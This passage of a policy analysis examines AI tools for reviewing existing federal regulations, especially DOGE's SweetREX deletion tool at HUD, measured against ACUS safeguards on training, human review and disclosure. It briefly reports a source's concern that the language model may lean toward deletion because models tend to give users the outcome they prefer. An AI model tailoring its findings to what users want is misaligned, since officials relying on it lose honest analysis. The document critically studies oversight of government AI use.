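Costs and benefits are harder for these tools to assess. In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, Reeve Bull, who ran Virginia's regulatory office, describes a tool that produced a preliminary analysis of a rule in about 20 seconds, or a fuller one with published sources in 15 to 20 minutes. He suggests using the results to draw a "heat map" of rules that deserve a closer look. When the tool found no source for a figure, it made an educated guess and disclosed that it had done so. Disclosure helps, but an official looking only at the map might not know which scores rest on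 guesses.

Virginia has not shown how accurate the analysis was. Its final report says agencies streamlined 35.7% of regulatory requirements, but gives no precision or recall for the AI. The AI also cannot account for the whole reduction, because the state had already passed its original 25% target when the pilot began.

### Which of the 2023 obstacles remain?

Running the software is now cheap. STARA's search for San Francisco commissions took 20 minutes and $0.86 of computing, compared with an estimated $3,000 of staff time. The cheaper police-policy system checked almost the whole library for $13. These figures exclude the cost of building the systems, but buying a pilot can also be affordable. Virginia's three-month contract with the AI company Vulcan Technologies cost $150,000, according to WHRO (2025).

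Agencies also no longer need to redraft their rules in a special format, because language models can read ordinary legal prose, but they still need to prepare the text. In its first full run, the police-policy system lost 67 of the 127 related pairs before any model processed them, because of faults such as one part of a document overwriting another. Virginia's regulations often did not cite all the statutes they were based on, so a tool had to search all state and federal law. That search was slow, and Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management found it prone to false positives.

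The skeptics' objection to an all-encompassing algorithm is weaker now that a user can describe a new search in plain English. Their point about expertise has held up better, since San Francisco still needed its departments to say which reports mattered. An agency that buys a tool will also need people with the time and knowledge to decide which results matter.

These tools also need upkeep. CDAO announced that it would retire the GAMECHANGER application on June 26, 2026, and move policy search to GenAI.mil. *CDAO to Move GAMECHANGER Policy Search Tool Onto GenAI.mil* (Smith, 2026) reported that the platform already hosted commercial models. Agencies may need to replace even a successful tool within a few years, and they will need to retest its accuracy when the model changes.

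## What safeguards does the recommendation ask for, and has practice followed them?

ACUS asks agencies to train the staff who use these tools, check the output before relying on it, and tell the public how they used it. The best-documented case since then is SweetREX, an AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, pitched to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2025. HUD staff started from SweetREX's proposed deletions, though they could override its output on any section. HUD does not list the tool in its public AI inventory.

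### What paragraphs 2 to 9 ask for

ACUS uses "should ensure" for only three safeguards: training for staff, careful assessment of the output, and public access to key information about the tool. It says agencies "should consider" several others, so an agency can comply by thinking about a step and deciding against it.

Under Paragraph 2, agencies should consider whether to build a tool, borrow one from another agency, or buy one. They should also check whether a suitable tool already exists and consult agencies that have used one. If nothing suitable exists, they should consider whether they have the expertise to build one.

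Under paragraph 3, agencies should ensure that staff who use a tool understand its capabilities and risks, and that decision makers "carefully assess the output before relying on it". The ACUS committee's April 2023 text gave both duties to decision makers who use the tools. The final version extends training to other staff, but an official who only reads the results might now go untrained, even though that official must still judge whether the results are right.

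Under paragraph 5, agencies that publish plans for retrospective reviews, or descriptions of particular reviews, should disclose whether they use algorithmic tools and explain how. Under paragraph 6, when a tool's analysis will influence a new rulemaking, the agency should explain how the tool contributed to the decision to start it. Both paragraphs use a plain "should", and neither applies if an agency publishes nothing about a review and the review leads to no new rulemaking.

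Paragraph 7 asks agencies to share their experiences with each other and to consider setting up internal oversight for approving a tool and checking it later. This advice is weak, given how many conflicts such tools can miss. No paragraph specifically asks an agency to measure a tool's error rate, although an internal evaluation could include that.

The last two paragraphs contain the requests to GSA, for shared findings, and to OMB, for guidance.

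### From public source code to "open-source options"

Paragraph 4 changed the most between April and June. The ACUS committee wanted agencies to ensure that a tool's source code was public and that the tool worked with other government systems. If an agency used a closed tool, it had to ensure that staff and the public could get key information about the tool's development, operation and use.

The adopted text asks agencies only to consider open-source options and options that work well with other systems. But it widens the duty to provide key information so that it covers every tool, including open-source ones. This helps readers who can't interpret code and would learn more from a plain account of what the software did.

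Sharkey takes the stricter view that the tools "must be open source", a statement NYU Law quoted back to her in December 2023. Her main reason was vendor lock-in. An agency that depends on one company's software may find it hard to switch, and she did not want any agency "beholden to one particular private contractor". With open code, another company or the agency itself can take over the maintenance.

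Publishing code helps less when a tool is built on a language model, because the agency may still depend on the company that sells the model. To avoid lock-in, the agency would also need to be able to swap one model for another. Outsiders who want to know why a tool flagged a rule would need the prompt (the written instructions to the model) and the model's version. Both could reasonably count as "key information", but ACUS does not define the term.

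OMB's current policy is closer to the adopted text than to the committee's draft. Under OMB's memo on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies should continue to use open-source offerings responsibly, after checking that the models meet federal AI policy. The memo does not make open source a condition of purchase.

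### Does a tool that only flags rules need public comment?

In her 2021 article, Sharkey calls for more public participation, including enhanced notice and comment, whenever AI drives a retrospective review. Lawyers commonly apply the full demands of the APA only when the government uses AI to "determine" a decision, not when it uses AI to "support" one. Sharkey rejects that distinction because an agency can point to a "human in the loop" to present a tool as mere support, and so shield it from disclosure and review.

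According to The Regulatory Review, she argues that even corrections of misspellings deserve more notice, because they may lead to more substantial changes later. Ideally, she says, an agency would take comments before using AI to review its rules at all. But she concedes that strict disclosure requirements might lead officials to avoid AI, and that how much an agency should disclose depends on the rule's subject and importance.

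Sharkey's argument would require too much when a tool only flags candidates for correction. For example, a tool might flag a dead cross-reference, and a lawyer then looks up the section and finds that it has moved. The reason for the correction would be the same if an intern had spotted the error. A comment period on the software would delay the correction by months and provide very little information.

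An agency can involve the public with less work by issuing a direct final rule. It publishes the change and invites comments at the same time, and the change takes effect only if nobody submits a significant objection. ACUS endorsed wider use of such methods in December 2024, noting that some public engagement may be appropriate even when notice and comment is unnecessary. HHS could have used a direct final rule for its 2020 corrections.

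Flagging matters more when it sets an agency's agenda. Suppose a tool searches housing rules for burdens on landlords but never for gaps in tenant protections. Officials might have good reasons for each repeal, yet the repeals as a whole would still reflect what the tool looked for. Sharkey raises a similar worry about an administration directing AI at the rules for particular industries. Disclosure under paragraph 6 would help by letting commenters see how the agency chose its targets. ACUS adopted much of her case for disclosure, but not her proposal for public comment on the tools.

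The APA may already require some of this disclosure. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, notes that agencies must reveal the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they use. Ascher accepts that these duties may not cover every use of AI. In a comment on a proposed civil service rule, Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, asked which AI product the agency had used, if any, what prompts staff had given it, and how they had checked the results.

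Agencies also have to give reasons for their rules. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. One difficulty is that people generally cannot tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This should not matter if an official can defend a repeal from the statute and the evidence, but if the official simply agreed with the tool, there may be no other reasoning for a court to review.

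### How SweetREX works

SweetREX takes its name from Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate who had taken leave from his undergraduate studies. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained the HUD presentation and instructions through records requests, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. The released reviewer guide and slides, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe a process with four main steps:

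1. The tool reads each section of HUD's regulations alongside the statutes that the CFR cites as authority for it. It judges whether a statute requires the section, and proposes deleting all of it, part of it or nothing.
2. Policy staff receive a spreadsheet with one row per section. They agree, disagree, or exclude the section from the exercise, and lawyers can review their choices.
3. The tool drafts both a proposed rule and a direct final rule from the completed spreadsheet, including the explanations that staff typed in. Lawyers edit the drafts.
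4. After the public comments, the tool groups the arguments it finds. Staff choose which ones belong in the final rule, and the tool drafts that too.

DOGE told reviewers that the proposed eliminations were "the default case". To keep a section that the tool would delete, a reviewer had to write about three or four sentences explaining why it was essential. Deleting a section that the tool would keep took about one sentence, and agreeing with a deletion took none. Keeping 500 such sections would therefore take a reviewer at least 1,500 sentences of explanation.

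The APA requires agencies to give reasons for repealing a rule as well as for making one, even if, as DOGE could argue, an agency should be able to say why it needs a rule. The tool uses the reviewers' explanations in its drafts, so a one-sentence case for deletion is a poor basis for the agency's stated reasons.

The tool's main question, whether a statute requires a section, is also strange, because Congress often gives an agency power to make rules without requiring any particular rule. A HUD rule on how long landlords must keep inspection records, for instance, could be lawful even if no statute required it. Yet the guide treats a section that is not "statutorily required" as one that "lacks a statutory basis". A reviewer who accepted that wording could delete a lawful rule for supposedly exceeding HUD's powers.

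DOGE based its nine criteria for deletion on an executive order and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The Court told judges to decide for themselves whether an agency had stayed within its authority, but it did not say that a rule is valid only if a statute requires it. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that it was "just infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgments about such a recent and sweeping decision.

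ACUS left most of this work out of its recommendation. The nine criteria include whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its benefits, whether it impedes innovation, and whether it raises constitutional concerns. Only the criterion on redundant rules clearly matches paragraph 1. No criterion covers outdated rules, although DOGE invited staff to add outdated requirements that the tool had missed.

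### Do staff really decide?

DOGE answered that "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions". That claim has some support, since reviewers could reject any deletion or restore a single clause, and lawyers were to rewrite the drafts before sending them to OMB. The guide advised full notice and comment for deletions that might be controversial. DOGE also promised to cut rulemaking time by more than 90% and free staff for more valuable work.

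Reviewers mark in the spreadsheet whether they agree with each finding, so HUD could count how often its experts rejected the tool's advice. That would improve on what HHS did, because HHS never gave such a figure. The count would be hard to interpret if staff agreed with some deletions only because agreeing was easier.

One of FedScoop's sources, who was familiar with the records requests, feared that the model would be biased toward deletion because language models tend to produce the outcome their users prefer. That is plausible, but the source offered no test of it. The default is a stronger concern because it appears in DOGE's written instructions. Experts at a 2025 event covered by Newhouse (2025) warned that people may rely on an AI answer because it sounds confident, and said that many of the government's technology staff had left. An agency with fewer experts will find it harder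 to challenge a long list of confidently worded findings.

According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, three HUD employees confirmed to The Washington Post that HUD staff had used the tool, and one said it had misread the law several times. The Post had obtained slides for what appears to be the same tool under another name. In the slides, DOGE claimed that HUD had used it for decisions on 1,083 sections, and that 100,000 of the more than 200,000 federal regulations could be eliminated.

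It is unknown whether SweetREX led to the repeal of any rule. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents or the Federal Register, and HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions. The wider deregulation drive has continued. The administration's 2026 plan targets 702 rules, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026). These figures do not show how much of the work involves AI.

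### SweetREX against the safeguards

The ACUS safeguards are a useful standard for a tool with higher stakes than a spell checker, although ACUS did not write them for this kind of task.

| What ACUS asks for | Wording | SweetREX at HUD |
|---|---|---|
| Check for existing tools and consult experienced agencies | "should" | A DOGE slide credits its own tool with all 13 features listed and an unnamed "Other ai" with none. |
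| Train staff in capabilities and risks | "should ensure" | The guide explains how to fill in the spreadsheet, but not what errors to expect. |
| Assess the output before relying on it | "should ensure" | Staff review each section, with deletion as the default. |
| Look at open-source options | "should consider" | The guide and slides do not mention any. |
| Make key information public | "should ensure" | The criteria became public through a records request, without the full prompts. |
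| Disclose the tool in review plans and new rules | "should" | HUD has not said publicly whether it used the tool. |
| Set up internal oversight of the tool | "should consider" | Policy and legal staff sign off on sections, but the guide has no procedure for testing the tool. |

SweetREX comes closest to the recommendation on human review, though mostly in form. The spreadsheet entry is the same whether a reviewer studies the statute for an hour or clicks "agree" after ten seconds. In Paragraph 3, ACUS calls for careful assessment but gives agencies no way to tell whether a reviewer has done it. Requiring reviewers to give a reason for every deletion would be an easy improvement.

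The failure on openness is clearer. DOGE boasted of more than 8,000 words of prompts, but the released slides about them are marked "Exemption 5", the part of the Freedom of Information Act that protects internal deliberations. Readers can see the nine criteria but not how DOGE told the model to apply them.

Federal agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with limited exceptions, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). SweetREX may be missing from HUD's inventory for an innocent reason, such as an exception or an abandoned trial, but HUD has not given one. Other agencies have reported similar software. The Treasury Department, for example, disclosed a tool that can identify rules to rescind and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

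### What have OMB, Congress and ACUS done since?

OMB does not appear to have issued the guidance that paragraph 9 requests. Its list of memoranda from January 2025 through June 24, 2026 includes several on AI and several on deregulation, but none with a title about algorithmic tools in retrospective review. OMB's Office of the Chief Information Officer did host a video call about SweetREX in August 2025, according to Wired's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*.

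Congress could require the guidance. The Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in February 2025, would give OMB 18 months to issue guidance on using technology, including AI, to review existing rules, and on training staff to do so. Agencies would have to submit plans within two years and begin their reviews within 180 days after that, according to Congress.wiki (2025). *Modernizing Retrospective Review Act*, a one-page case for the bill from Lee's office, attributes the limits of current reviews to a lack of people to go through thousands of rules.

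The Senate bill has not moved beyond its first committee. A House committee approved that chamber's version by 24 votes to 18 in May 2025, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review* (2025). Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one before then. An earlier version lapsed after reaching the full House in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

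ACUS has not revisited the use of these tools in retrospective review, but in December 2024 it adopted a recommendation on using them in enforcement. In it, ACUS asks agencies to consult interested or affected people about the tools' benefits and harms, give the public a way to complain, and consider whether a tool will shift decisions away from officials. The 2023 recommendation contains none of this advice. That difference made sense at the time, because enforcement affects particular people more directly than a search for broken citations does, but it makes less sense for a tool that proposes which housing rules to repeal.

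None of the eight recommendations that ACUS adopted in the first half of 2026 was about algorithmic review of existing rules. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) lists the six new projects for which ACUS sought consultants in April. None of those is about such review either, although one concerns how agencies process public comments.
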